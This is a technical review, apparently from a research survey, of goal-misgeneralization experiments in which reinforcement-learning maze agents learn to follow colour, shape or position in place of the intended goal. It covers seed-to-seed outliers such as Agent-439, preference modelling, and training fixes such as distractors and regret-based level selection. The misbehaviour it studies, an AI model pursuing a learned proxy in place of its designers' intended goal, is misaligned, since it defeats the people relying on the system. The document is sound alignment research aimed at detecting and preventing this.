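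Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain the behaviour of the 100 agents that learned to find a red line on a black background. A pure red line appears only in the red channel, so these agents had no choice of channel, and the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. They then offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem. Both are equally bright in the red channel, where the yellow line looks just like the training goal. An agent that relies on that channel has no reason to favour the gem, but about half the agents pursued it and the other half pursued the line.

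A possible explanation, which they do not propose, is that training does not teach the network how to respond to green on a goal, because the red line has no green in it. In the simple scoring rule above, with weight *r* on the red channel and *g* on the green channel, training requires *r* to be positive but leaves *g* open. The yellow line scores 255(*r* + *g*) and the red gem 255*r*, so the line wins if *g* is positive and the gem wins if *g* is negative. If *g* stays near its random starting value, each happens about half the time.

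This would explain the even split. An arbitrary feature of the network would still decide the outcome, but that feature would be how the agent responds to channels it never needed, rather than which channel it uses. This is only a conjecture, and the walls and the mouse complicate it, because they may also contain green and may therefore have influenced the weights during training. Tests on the existing agents could check it. If the conjecture is right, those that chose the yellow line over the red gem should be less likely than the others to steer around green lines.

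Agent-1983 (the researchers name agents after their seeds) may be an extreme case of the same thing. It trained on a red line on black, but it slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem, and given a blue line and a green one, it ran competently to the blue. The researchers call this peculiar because nothing in the agent's training rewarded seeking anything blue. The behaviour would be less mysterious if the agent's untrained response to blue resembled its trained response to red.

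### The 512 white-line agents

Agents can also differ in ways that are too rare to show up among 100 seeds. To look for such cases, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line on a black background. White is (255, 255, 255), so the line appears in all three channels and agents have more ways to detect it. Each agent took 11 tests, and each test gave a preference rate and a mean episode length, for a total of 22 numbers per agent. The researchers searched these numbers with clustering and outlier-detection programs and by sorting them.

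Some individual agents fit the channel explanation well. Agent-1278 very strongly preferred blue lines and lost its ability when the maze contained only a red and a green line. An agent that relies on the blue channel alone should behave this way, since it can't see either line. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line to a yellow one. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, so these agents seem to ignore blue.

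If every agent picked one channel at random, about a third of the 512 would behave like Agent-1278, and about two thirds would be indifferent between white and yellow, as Agent-56 and Agent-3824 were. But the researchers listed these agents as oddities, which suggests that nearly all the others combined information from several channels. The literal claim that an agent detects the goal through one arbitrary channel therefore seems wrong for the white-line agents. The weaker claim that chance influences how much weight an agent gives to each channel could still be true.

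Other agents on the list are harder to interpret.

- Agent-2875 did worse than an agent moving at random when both lines had single-channel colours, and it had a strong liking for purple lines.
- Agent-410 shared Agent-1278's strong preference for blue lines but coped well with a red and a green one.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test. Agent-9986 had no colour preference either, but it was much less capable with single-channel colours.
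- Agent-9510 lost much of its ability in mazes with two white lines, although both were exact copies of its training goal.

The best-known case is Agent-439, the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem (the colour match) to a yellow line (the shape match) while remaining highly capable.

Most of the other 511 agents apparently preferred a white line to a yellow one, so they could detect the missing blue. But hardly any of them strongly preferred the white gem to the yellow line, even though the gem had the blue that the line lacked. This suggests that the line's shape mattered more to them than one missing colour channel. They may also have been indifferent between the two objects, and deciding between these explanations would require the full distribution of preference rates. In either case, the strong preference for colour that the original experiment seemed to reveal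 almost disappears when the object with the goal's shape keeps two of the goal's three colour channels.

Agent-8894 gives clearer evidence that at least one network used shape. It was one of the 100 agents trained on a yellow line on black, and it preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to the yellow gem. (The paper gives two different positions for it in the regression plot, but the same ordering both times.) The scoring rule that ignores shape can't produce this ordering. Preferring green to red requires *g* to be greater than *r*. Preferring the red line to the yellow gem requires *r* to be greater than *r* + *g*, so *g* must be negative, and *r*, being smaller, must be negative too. A yellow line would then score less than the black floor, and the agent could not have learned to seek it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek likewise suggest that this agent learned both shape and colour,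 and that it likes green, but not as much as it likes lines.

### How much one agent in 512 can show

Agent-439's behaviour isn't a fluke of the test levels, because a strong preference over 1,000 episodes is many standard errors away from indifference. Agent-6406 had a weaker pattern that does look like a fluke. It slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, which would be circular and therefore irrational, but the rates were all between 45% and 50%, and the researchers attributed the pattern to statistical noise.

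With one case in 512 agents, an exact 95% confidence interval for how common such agents are runs from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. Even that is too generous, because the researchers searched more than 11,000 numbers for anything unusual rather than deciding in advance to look for agents that prefer white gems to yellow lines. In a table of that size, some agent will always be the most extreme in some respect. A fair estimate would require a new set of agents and a criterion fixed beforehand.

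The case shows that the same training procedure can produce a capable agent whose choice differs from that of hundreds of others, and that small studies will usually miss such agents. If the true rate is 1 in 512, a study with ten seeds has a 2% chance of including one, and a study with 100 seeds has an 18% chance. Ordinary tests of ability wouldn't reveal the difference, because Agent-439 is good at mazes.

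Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether similar outliers could exist among the largest AI models, which are too expensive to train hundreds of times. As evidence, they cite an earlier set of language models that differed only in their seeds, in which some models stood out on a measure of gender bias. The closest thing to a larger test since then is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which studied 50 training runs of language models, ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was largely stable. Only two runs, both of the largest size, had accuracy scores far from those of the other runs of that size, and only those two had sudden spikes in training error.

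Those two runs are outliers in performance, though, whereas Agent-439 is an outlier in what it pursues. Fifty runs would also have only about a 9% chance of including a 1-in-512 case. The agreement between seeds is more relevant to the maze agents. Models of the same size with different seeds had similar overall accuracy but agreed only moderately in their answers to individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on gender bias, but they suspect that these reflect unreliable tests more than real differences between the models, which somewhat weakens the earlier evidence from language models.

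### Limits of the simplified maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the effect may matter only in toy problems. Photographs rarely contain pure red or pure yellow, so an object in a real scene would seldom disappear completely from a colour channel. They also warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold after retraining with another seed, and this applies to the original yellow-line agent too.

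The paper's abstract attributes the behaviour to the colour channels without qualification, while the conclusion attributes only "part of" it to them. The conclusion fits the evidence better, because the regression leaves 44% of the variation unexplained and the red-line agents split evenly.

The researchers' main reservation is that their mazes may be too simple for agents to need to learn anything as general as "line" or "yellow". They removed most of the variety to make the experiment cleaner, so the agents only ever saw 5×5 mazes, on a plain background in most of the conditions. They say they would expect more complex agents that learn from images to have a preference between colour and shape, even if the maze agents don't.

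## Preferences over 24 objects: a 2026 study in which shape is usually stronger

Every agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained had to find a line, and the only other shape in their tests was a gem, so their results could reflect something about lines rather than shape in general. Brown and Young, whose study appeared in May 2026, varied the shape of the training goal as well as its colour. They trained agents on twelve goals and tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects. On average, the goal's shape influenced an agent's choices more than its colour did, but agents differed widely. An agent trained on a red cross followed the cross shape, while one trained on a red diamond followed the red.

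### Twelve goals and 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young's mazes are 8×8 grids of squares. The maze generator turns each square into a wall with probability 0.2 and discards any maze with an open square that the agent couldn't reach. It then puts the agent and the goal on random open squares. Each square is 16×16 pixels, so the network receives a 128×128-pixel image in which every object's shape is coarse but recognizable. The walls are black and the agent is grey.

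The training goal is a black, red or blue cross (×), plus sign, diamond or ring. That makes twelve combinations, and in the simplest version of the experiment Brown and Young trained one agent on each. The tests add one colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that never occur in training. Four colours and six shapes give 24 objects, which form 276 pairs of different objects. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

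Only a few of these pairs are cue-conflict tests. For the agent that trained on a red cross, five objects match the goal in colour alone and three match it in shape alone, so 15 of the 276 pairs set a colour match against a shape match. Another 105 pairs contain nothing red and no cross, and these show what else the agent came to value while it learned to find a red cross.

The study covers 298 agents. All but the twelve described here went through a second stage of training, trained with a distracting object in the maze, or both.

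### Elo scores and coherent preferences

An episode can end at the first object, at the second, or at neither. To summarize all three outcomes, Brown and Young use Elo scores, which chess federations use to rank players. Each object gets a score $V$ for each agent, and the probability that the agent picks object A over object B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

If two objects have equal scores, the agent is equally likely to pick either one. With a lead of 200 points, the agent picks the higher-scoring object in 76% of decided episodes, and with a lead of 400 points, it does so in 91%.

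Brown and Young treat "neither" as an extra competitor. Suppose an agent reaches object A in 60 episodes, object B in 20 and neither in 20. They turn this result into three matches by leaving out one outcome at a time. A beats both B and "neither" by 60 to 20, and B draws with "neither". A score of 191 for A and 0 for the other two reproduces all three matches. After fitting, they shift each agent's scores so that "neither" always has 0. A negative score therefore means that the agent is more likely to reach neither object than to reach that one. Most objects had negative scores for most agents, so the agents didn't simply run to whatever was in the maze.

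Scores like these make sense only if an agent's preferences are coherent. No set of scores could describe an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To check for coherence, Brown and Young split each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three of the groups and predicted the choices in the fourth. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties, in which the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

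Even a perfectly coherent agent would probably score below 100%. With 100 episodes per pair, an agent that is indifferent between two objects will show a difference of 10 points or more over a third of the time, and which object comes out ahead is unpredictable. The agents therefore seem to have had fairly stable rankings of the 24 objects. But so few pairs are cue conflicts that an agent could do well on this check and still be erratic when colour and shape conflict.

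### Which features count for most

Brown and Young score each feature by averaging an agent's scores for all objects that have it. An agent's score for red is its mean over the six red objects, and its score for the cross shape is its mean over the four crosses. They then average each feature's score over the agents that had that feature in their training goal. This average measures salience, meaning how strongly a feature of the training goal drives later choices.

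Shapes generally scored higher than colours, with the cross highest and black lowest. The method gives shape a small advantage because the training goal, a red cross, is one of only four crosses but one of six red objects, so it raises the average for crosses more than the average for red objects. If a matching colour and a matching shape were each worth 300 points, shape would appear to lead by 25 points, which is too little to explain a strong preference.

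Whether colour or shape is the stronger cue depends on the particular features, even within this one study. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Both agents had the same network and training procedure.

Black is a special case because the walls are black too. An agent can find a red cross by heading for anything red, but an agent that heads for anything black will run into walls, since a typical maze has about a dozen of them. Training on a black goal therefore penalizes following colour, just as training with a randomly placed line penalizes relying on position. Brown and Young report that agents with black goals generalized by shape instead of colour, but this isn't evidence about which cue a network follows when either would earn the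 reward. Averages that include black overstate shape's lead in that situation.

### A model that predicts choices from the training goal

Brown and Young also wanted to use a description of an agent's training to predict what the agent will pursue. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten adjustable numbers and simulates the training on those numbers.

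The model describes an object by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and a 0 everywhere else. The ten adjustable numbers, $w$, represent what the agent has learned so far. A fixed 10×10 table $S$, the saliency matrix, translates them into a value for each feature, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its two features:

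$$v = \phi \cdot Sw = \text{value of its colour} + \text{value of its shape}$$

Ending an episode at neither object has value 0. The model turns values into choices by the rule

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}+1}$$

where the 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, for "neither". This is the same rule as the Elo formula on a different scale, and one unit of $v$ equals about 174 Elo points.

In simulated training, the goal $g$ is the only object, so the chance of reaching it is $P = e^{v_g}/(e^{v_g}+1)$. The model changes $w$ in small steps to increase $P + \tau h(P)$. The second term is an entropy bonus, which is largest when $P$ is one half and so holds the agent back from complete certainty. Each step changes $w$ in proportion to

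$$(1-\tau v_g)\,P(1-P)\,S^T\phi_g$$

The factor $1-\tau v_g$ shrinks as the goal becomes more valuable, and learning stops when it reaches zero at $v_g = 1/\tau$. The factor $P(1-P)$ affects only the speed of learning. Every step is in the direction $S^T\phi_g$, which depends only on the goal's features and the saliency matrix.

If $w$ starts at zero, training must therefore leave it at some multiple of $S^T\phi_g$. Multiplying by $S$ again gives the value of any other object $\phi'$:

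$$v' = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^T\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^T\phi_g}$$

All the information about generalization is now in the table $SS^T$. The entry for two features, such as red and ring, gives the amount by which training on one raises the value of the other. Brown and Young interpret the table as a measure of how similarly the network treats different objects. Each diagonal entry gives the amount by which training on a feature raises that feature's own value, so the diagonal entries work as learning rates and provide a second measure of salience.

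None of this determines what $S$ contains. Brown and Young fitted it, along with $\tau$ and a starting value for $w$, to the choices of all 298 agents. The fit has 57 adjustable numbers in total, and every agent shares them. These are the diagonal entries for the seven features that occur in training goals:

| Feature | Diagonal entry of $SS^T$ |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.88 |
| Ring | 6.14 |
| Plus | 6.12 |
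| Blue | 4.84 |
| Red | 4.52 |
| Diamond | 3.50 |
| Black | 1.59 |

For an agent that starts from zero, the feature with the larger diagonal entry gains more from training, because the entry that links the goal's two features adds the same amount to both. By this measure, shape gains more for ten of the twelve training goals, all except the red diamond and the blue diamond. In Brown and Young's model, colour would have come out ahead every time if they had used only those two goals, and shape would have if they had left out diamonds.

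The model's diagonal entries for green (2.75), the circle (2.77) and the hollow diamond (1.45) are less reliable, because no agent trained on a green, circular or hollow-diamond goal. The only evidence for these values is how agents with other goals responded to such objects.

### What the networks treat as similar shapes

In the rest of the table, the fitted similarities seem to depend more on whether a shape is filled or hollow than on its outline. The diamond and the hollow diamond have the same outline, but their entry in $SS^T$ is practically zero (−0.003). The diamond is most similar to the circle, at 1.28, and the ring is most similar to the hollow diamond, at 0.73.

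This may help to explain why the diamond is weak. The walls in these mazes are solid squares, so a filter that responds to any solid patch, whatever its colour, would respond to both walls and diamonds, and the agent would need colour to tell them apart. A cross or a ring looks much less like a wall, so its shape is a more reliable guide. Brown and Young don't test this idea, but a simple test would be to train new agents in mazes with hollow or striped walls. If the idea is right, the diamond and black are both weak because they resemble something worthless in every maze.

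### A worked example

The published table is enough to calculate what the model expects in a cue-conflict test. Take an agent that trained on a red diamond and now has to choose between a red ring, the colour match, and a blue diamond, the shape match. Each object has two features and so does the goal, so each object's total has four entries. With $w$ starting at zero, the totals before scaling are

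$$\text{red ring} = \underbrace{4.516}_{\text{red, red}} + \underbrace{0.352}_{\text{red, diamond}} + \underbrace{0.449}_{\text{ring, red}} - \underbrace{1.178}_{\text{ring, diamond}} = 4.139$$

$$\text{blue diamond} = \underbrace{-0.477}_{\text{blue, red}} + \underbrace{0.250}_{\text{blue, diamond}} + \underbrace{0.352}_{\text{diamond, red}} + \underbrace{3.500}_{\text{diamond, diamond}} = 3.625$$

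For an agent that trained on a red cross, the same method gives 3.095 for a red ring and 7.866 for a blue cross.

Each object's value is its total divided by the goal's own total (8.720 for the red diamond, 12.570 for the red cross) and by the fitted $\tau$ of 0.698. After the red diamond, the red ring has a value of 0.68 and the blue diamond 0.60. The choice rule predicts that the agent reaches the red ring in 41% of episodes, the blue diamond in 38% and neither in 21%. After the red cross, the red ring has a value of 0.35 and the blue cross 0.90, and the predicted rates are 29% for the red ring, 50% for the blue cross and 21% for neither.

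The model correctly predicts a preference for colour after the red diamond and for shape after the red cross, but the predicted preferences are much too weak. Excluding episodes that end at neither object, the model predicts that the red-diamond agent will choose the red ring only 52% of the time, whereas Brown and Young describe the real agent's preference for red as strong.

Part of the problem could be the assumption that $w$ starts at zero. In the fitted model, all ten numbers start at −0.372, which makes an untrained agent slightly reluctant to pursue anything. The table compares the two starting points, again leaving out episodes that end at neither object.

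| Training goal | Colour match or shape match? | Colour match, zero start | Colour match, fitted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | Red ring or blue diamond | 52% | 43% |
| Red cross | Red ring or blue cross | 37% | 13% |

The fitted start improves the prediction for the red cross, since 87% for the blue cross is a strong preference for shape. But it makes the one for the red diamond worse, because the model now predicts that the agent will somewhat favour the blue diamond.

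This happens because, according to $SS^T$, training on a diamond lowers the value of rings, so a red ring is at a disadvantage unrelated to its colour. If a red plus sign replaces the ring, the fitted model predicts that the agent chooses the red object 67% of the time. The model also predicts that the agent prefers a red circle, a red cross and a red hollow diamond to the blue diamond. Brown and Young's description of the red-diamond agent refers to averages over many objects, so a single pair can show the opposite preference without contradicting it. But the result of a test with only one colour match and one shape match, such as the yellow gem and the red line, may depend as much on the particular substitute as on the cue.

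### How well the model fits

Brown and Young measure their model's errors by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the observed rates and grows the more they differ. Their model scores 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a model that gives all three outcomes the same probability.

For comparison, they also fitted values directly to each agent's observed choices, rather than predicting the values from training. Giving every object its own value for each agent lowers the error to 0.092. Requiring each object's value to be the sum of a colour value and a shape value raises it to 0.125. The agents therefore responded to some combinations in a way that a simple sum can't express, but the sum describes most of their behaviour, which helps justify talking about "the value of red".

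When Brown and Young fitted the model to three quarters of the training histories and predicted the choices of agents from the remaining quarter, the error hardly changed (0.153), so the model's accuracy doesn't depend on having been fitted to the same agents. Excluding episodes that ended at neither object, the model predicted the preferred object in 79% of choices between two objects. Most of these choices again didn't put colour and shape in conflict, so the figure may be higher or lower for cue-conflict tests.

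### Why the earlier mazes gave a different answer

Langosco and colleagues found that agents preferred the colour match, and so did Ramanauskas and Şimşek when they used the same pair of objects. Brown and Young's mazes differ in many ways from those in the other two studies, so their different result has several possible explanations.

| | First demonstration (2022) | Retrained agents (2023) | 24 objects (2026) |
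|---|---|---|---|
| Maze size | 3×3 to 25×25 | 5×5 | 8×8 |
| Image in pixels | 64×64 | 64×64 | 128×128 |
| Width of a square in pixels | 2–3 in the largest mazes | about 13 | 16 |
| Network | IMPALA | IMPALA | NatureCNN |
| Training goals | yellow line | yellow, red or white line | black, red or blue; cross, plus, diamond or ring |
| Background | varied textures | textures, black or grey | the same in every maze, with black walls |
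| Agents per training condition | several, with one rate reported | 100 or 512 | one |

Object size seems the most obvious explanation for the reversal, but larger objects alone are not enough to reverse the preference for the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek enlarged the objects almost to the size in Brown and Young's mazes, and most of their agents still chose the gem. Larger objects may still be necessary, since an agent can't follow a shape it can't see. In the largest of the original mazes, an object was at most a few coloured pixels, which left the network little shape to learn. Nobody has varied object size while keeping everything else the same.

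Of the differences between this study and the earlier work, the choice of network is the least explored. Brown and Young used NatureCNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, while the earlier agents used a version of IMPALA with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. NatureCNN's first filters are 8×8 pixels, half as wide as an object in these mazes, so a single filter can match one arm of a cross. Filters in the second layer cover a patch 20 pixels wide, enough for the whole object. This design might make shape easy to pick up, but without a comparison on the same mazes, we can't tell whether IMPALA would behave differently.

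*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared the two networks on the platform game CoinRun. Agents with the IMPALA network did better on unseen levels than agents with NatureCNN, whatever the number of training levels. These results don't show which cue the agents followed, because the experiment measured how well they played and an agent can play well by following either cue.

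Brown and Young say that shape is usually stronger than colour because of the inductive biases of convolutional networks, and they cite experiments on image classifiers with a similar result. This is a plausible explanation of their own agents' behaviour, but it can't explain why the earlier agents behaved differently, because IMPALA is convolutional too. If convolution in general favoured shape, the yellow-line agents should have chosen the red line.

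The choice of colours and shapes matters more directly. Brown and Young's study shares no training goal with the earlier ones. Their mazes contain no lines and no yellow, which fills two colour channels. Their results show that replacing a cross with a diamond can reverse which cue is stronger, and a line might be a weak shape, like the diamond. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's tests with green lines and white gems had already made the evidence for colour less uniform than the 89% suggests, so the studies conflict less than they first appear to.

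The background may also matter. A white floor, unlike a black one, has the maximum value in every colour channel, so a red object is invisible in the red channel and appears dark in the green and blue channels. A blue object appears dark in the red and green channels, and a black object appears dark in all three.

Brown and Young's floor can't be black, since their agents had to see black walls and black goals against it. If it is close to white, then red, blue and black objects look alike in the green channel. An agent that relied on that channel could see the shape of every training goal but not its colour, so it would go for a blue cross as readily as a red one. It would appear to prefer shape for the same kind of reason that some of the yellow-line agents appeared to prefer colour.

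The fitted table suggests that this is at most part of the explanation. If most agents had been unable to tell red from blue, training on red would have made blue more valuable too, but the entry for the two colours is slightly negative (−0.48), compared with 4.52 for red with itself. Black does have a positive entry with each of the other colours, between 0.49 and 0.69, as expected if a black object shares two dark channels with each of them. Testing the same agents on a darker floor would show how much the background contributes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the background in their mazes and found that it affected how many agents chose the green line, but they didn't try a white background.

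Brown and Young used only one seed per agent, which mainly weakens their evidence for the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond. The red-line agents of 2023 showed that one agent can follow colour and another shape even when only their seeds differ, so chance could account for some of the contrast between the red-cross agent and the red-diamond agent.

Brown and Young acknowledge the limitation but argue that their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. This argument is stronger for averages than for individual agents. The estimate for the cross uses agents trained on black, red and blue crosses, and its large lead would be due to chance only if many of those agents happened to vary in the same direction. The accurate predictions for held-out agents also suggest that seeds aren't the main influence on the results. It is still unknown how much two agents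 trained on the red diamond with different seeds would differ.

The agents also differ in how much they gain from a short route. Brown and Young used a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a reward ten steps away is worth 60% of an immediate one. Langosco and colleagues used 0.999, which makes it worth 99%. A steeper discount gives an agent more reason to take whichever acceptable object is closer. That should weaken preferences in general, but it doesn't obviously favour shape.

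Of these differences, only the colours of the test objects, the background and the seed have been tested directly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested them with IMPALA agents trained on lines. An experiment on the effect of the network could train 100 NatureCNN agents to find a yellow line in the 5×5 mazes, then offer them the yellow gem and the red line. At 40 minutes per run, this would take a single graphics processor less than three days.

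## Training changes that alter which cue the agent follows

If an agent follows the wrong cue because two cues always appeared together in training, an obvious remedy is to train it on some levels that separate them. The best evidence that this works concerns position, which Langosco and colleagues separated from appearance in two games. There is less evidence for colour and shape, and most of it comes from Brown and Young. In both cases, an agent trained not to follow one unintended cue can end up following another.

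### Moving the coin and the cheese

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin. When every training level had the coin at the right-hand end, the agent learned to run right and generally ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random. Doing this in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often an agent ran past the coin, and doing it more often reduced this further. For comparison, the researchers estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin had some influence on their behaviour.

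It was harder to stop agents from relying on position in the maze with the cheese in the top right corner. The researchers varied the size of the region that could contain the cheese from 1 to 16. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. The agents likely did so because heading to the top right and then looking around is a good strategy when the cheese is always somewhere near there. By contrast, "run right" fails outright when the coin can be anywhere in the level, even if this is true of only a few levels.

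An agent can also pick up several unintended cues at once. In CoinRun, the network's critic gave its highest reward estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The actor, which chooses the moves, just went right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. A designer who noticed only that the agent ran right might have moved the coin to a wall at the left end, where going to the wall would still have reached the coin. Placing the coin at random breaks its link to both the wall and the right side of the level.

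But random placement can't separate colour from shape. The goal in the yellow-line maze was already placed randomly, and it was both yellow and a line wherever it appeared. Likewise, the CoinRun tests used the training coin in new places, so they can't show whether the improved agents recognized it by colour or shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek came closest to removing influences one at a time in the colour-or-shape maze. Agents trained on a red line against black still split between colour and shape, even with no textures or choice of colour channel to influence them. When both test objects were invisible, some agents trained on a yellow line reached one in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement, so they presumably had some search routine for when they couldn't see the goal.

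### A second training goal

Brown and Young copied their twelve single-goal agents and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a second goal, which was red or black and had one of the four training shapes. This gave 96 two-stage agents.

Agents trained on one goal and then another mostly kept the preferences they had learned first. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross did not have those two preferences. Averages over all the agents trained in two stages showed the same persistence, whether or not the two goals shared a feature.

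When an agent trained on two goals in turn and the goals shared a feature, its preference for that feature grew stronger and its preference for the new feature developed poorly. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

The learning curves show that many agents lost reward when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but some lost nothing, apparently because they already pursued one of the new goal's features. An agent that runs to anything red immediately earns reward from red crosses, so PPO has little to correct. Brown and Young compare this with blocking in animal learning, where an animal that has learned that a light signals food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

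The latent policy gradient model, in which training stops once the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$ (about 1.43), reproduces the pattern. The table shows the values calculated from the published similarity table, assuming every feature starts at zero.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
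| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | −0.08 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | −0.10 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.60. Only 0.83 remains to be learned, and a third of that goes to red. The last two rows differ only in the order of the goals, yet the cross ends up at 0.36 in one and 0.82 in the other. Brown and Young found such an order effect in the real agents, though only when the goals shared a feature. Order seems to explain little of the overall variation, since a version of the model that ignores it predicts the agents' choices almost as well (average error of 0.153 instead of 0.151).

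Further training can therefore strengthen an agent's reliance on the wrong cue. If an agent follows red and its designer wants it to follow shape, adding red goals of another shape would make the problem worse. Keeping the shape and changing the colour should work better. By the same calculation, an agent trained on a blue diamond values blue at 0.82 and the diamond shape at 0.61. Training it next on a red diamond raises the value of the shape to 0.98, above that of blue, but blue falls only to 0.80 because nothing in the second stage penalizes going to blue things.

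### Training with a distractor

Adding a second object to the training maze can penalize agents for following the unwanted cue. Brown and Young trained some agents with a distractor, an object that always had the same colour and shape and gave no reward. An agent gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it, so a detour to the distractor lowers its total reward.

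Suppose the goal is a red diamond and the distractor a red ring. Let $P_g$, $P_d$ and $P_0$ be the probabilities that the agent goes to the goal, the distractor or neither. Multiplying Brown and Young's gradient by their saliency matrix $S$ gives the direction in which a training step moves the features' values:

$$\Delta v \;\propto\; (1-P_g)\,SS^T\phi_g \;-\; P_d\,SS^T\phi_d$$

Here $\phi_g$ and $\phi_d$ list the features of the goal and the distractor. The formula omits a common factor that is positive until the agent reaches the goal about 81% of the time. The first term raises the goal's features and the second lowers the distractor's. Red belongs to both objects, so both terms affect it. If we ignore the influence of one feature on another, red gets $1-P_g-P_d = P_0$, while the diamond shape gets $1-P_g$.

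The table applies this to an untrained agent for which all available outcomes are equally likely. Each push is multiplied by the feature's own entry in $SS^T$.

| Feature | No distractor | Push with a red ring | Red ring as distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.26 | $P_0$ | 1.51 |
| Diamond | 1.75 | $1-P_g$ | 2.33 |
| Ring | 0 | $-P_d$ | −2.05 |

Red gains more than the diamond shape without the distractor, but less with it. Including the influence of features on each other widens this gap, with red gaining 1.59 and the diamond 2.84. The gap also grows during training. As the agent learns to reach one object or the other, $P_0$ shrinks and red stops gaining, but the diamond keeps gaining as long as the agent sometimes picks the ring.

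A blue diamond as the distractor would shift value towards colour instead, and a blue ring would favour neither cue because it shares neither colour nor shape with the goal. The theoretical answer to adamShimi's question about the 2021 agent is therefore that objects with the goal's colour but other shapes should push an agent towards shape.

The evidence for this effect is indirect. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained without distractors, it predicted the choices of agents trained with distractors about as well as it fitted the full data (an error of 0.154, compared with 0.366 for uniform guesses). They chart each agent's feature values but don't report how much a distractor changes them on average. The model may also overestimate the effect, because it treats going to the distractor as a final choice, whereas a real agent can walk over it and continue to the goal.

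The ring, with its value of −2.05, could become a new unintended cue. An agent can tell a red diamond from a red ring by seeking diamonds or by avoiding rings, and the model predicts that it learns both at similar speeds. If it relied mainly on avoiding rings, it would do well in training but still go to a red circle as readily as to a red diamond. Varying the distractor's shape from level to level should prevent this, but Brown and Young kept the shape fixed within each training stage.

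### Recolouring the goal

The most direct way to stop an agent from relying on colour would be to give the goal a different colour in each level. Stylized-ImageNet applies the same idea to photographs, repainting them so that texture no longer predicts the label. None of the maze studies cited here did this. Each of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents saw only one goal colour, and Brown and Young's saw at most two, one after the other.

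Their model does suggest what to expect. If the goal is always a diamond and takes $k$ colours equally often, every level raises the value of the diamond shape but only one level in $k$ raises the value of a given colour. Ignoring the influence of features on each other, shape and colour gain in the ratio

$$k \times \text{(shape's entry)} : \text{(colour's entry)}$$

With red alone, the figure is 3.50 for the diamond, the weakest of the training shapes, and 4.52 for colour, so colour leads. With red and blue, the diamond's figure is 7.00 and colour's is between 4.52 and 4.84, so two colours are enough to put the diamond ahead.

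However, the model has no value for "any object", the cue most likely to replace colour. Without distractors, an agent that goes to whatever isn't floor or wall would earn full reward whatever the goal's colour, without needing to recognize a diamond. Tested on a yellow gem and a red line, it would reach each about half the time. Brown and Young's results suggest that random colours could produce such an agent, since their agents pursued more kinds of objects after training on more features. The experiment would therefore need distractors as well as random colours, so that going to any object no longer earns full reward either.

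### Letting a program find the separating levels

All these remedies require the designer to know which cues to separate, which is a serious limitation. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they already suspected that the agent was following its position. With an unfamiliar task, the designer might never think of the cue the agent has learned.

In the most developed approach, from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an adversary picks the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. This shortfall is called regret. If the agent follows the wrong cue, its regret is low on levels where the cues agree and high on levels where they conflict. The adversary therefore picks the levels where they conflict, without anyone having to specify the cue.

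This matters most when conflicts are rare. If the designer wants the agent to go to lines, and 1% of the training levels contain a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that always goes for yellow loses only 1% of the available reward on average. But it loses all the reward in the levels with the gem, and the adversary will repeat those levels.

The researchers compared this approach with domain randomization, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. They trained IMPALA-style networks with PPO in three grid mazes. They varied the share of distinguishing levels, where the intended goal and the substitute diverge, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. One maze has cheese that is usually in a corner, and another has keys and chests. The third, "Cheese on a Dish", adapts the colour-or-shape maze. The agent earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which usually sits on a dish but is apart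 from it in the distinguishing levels.

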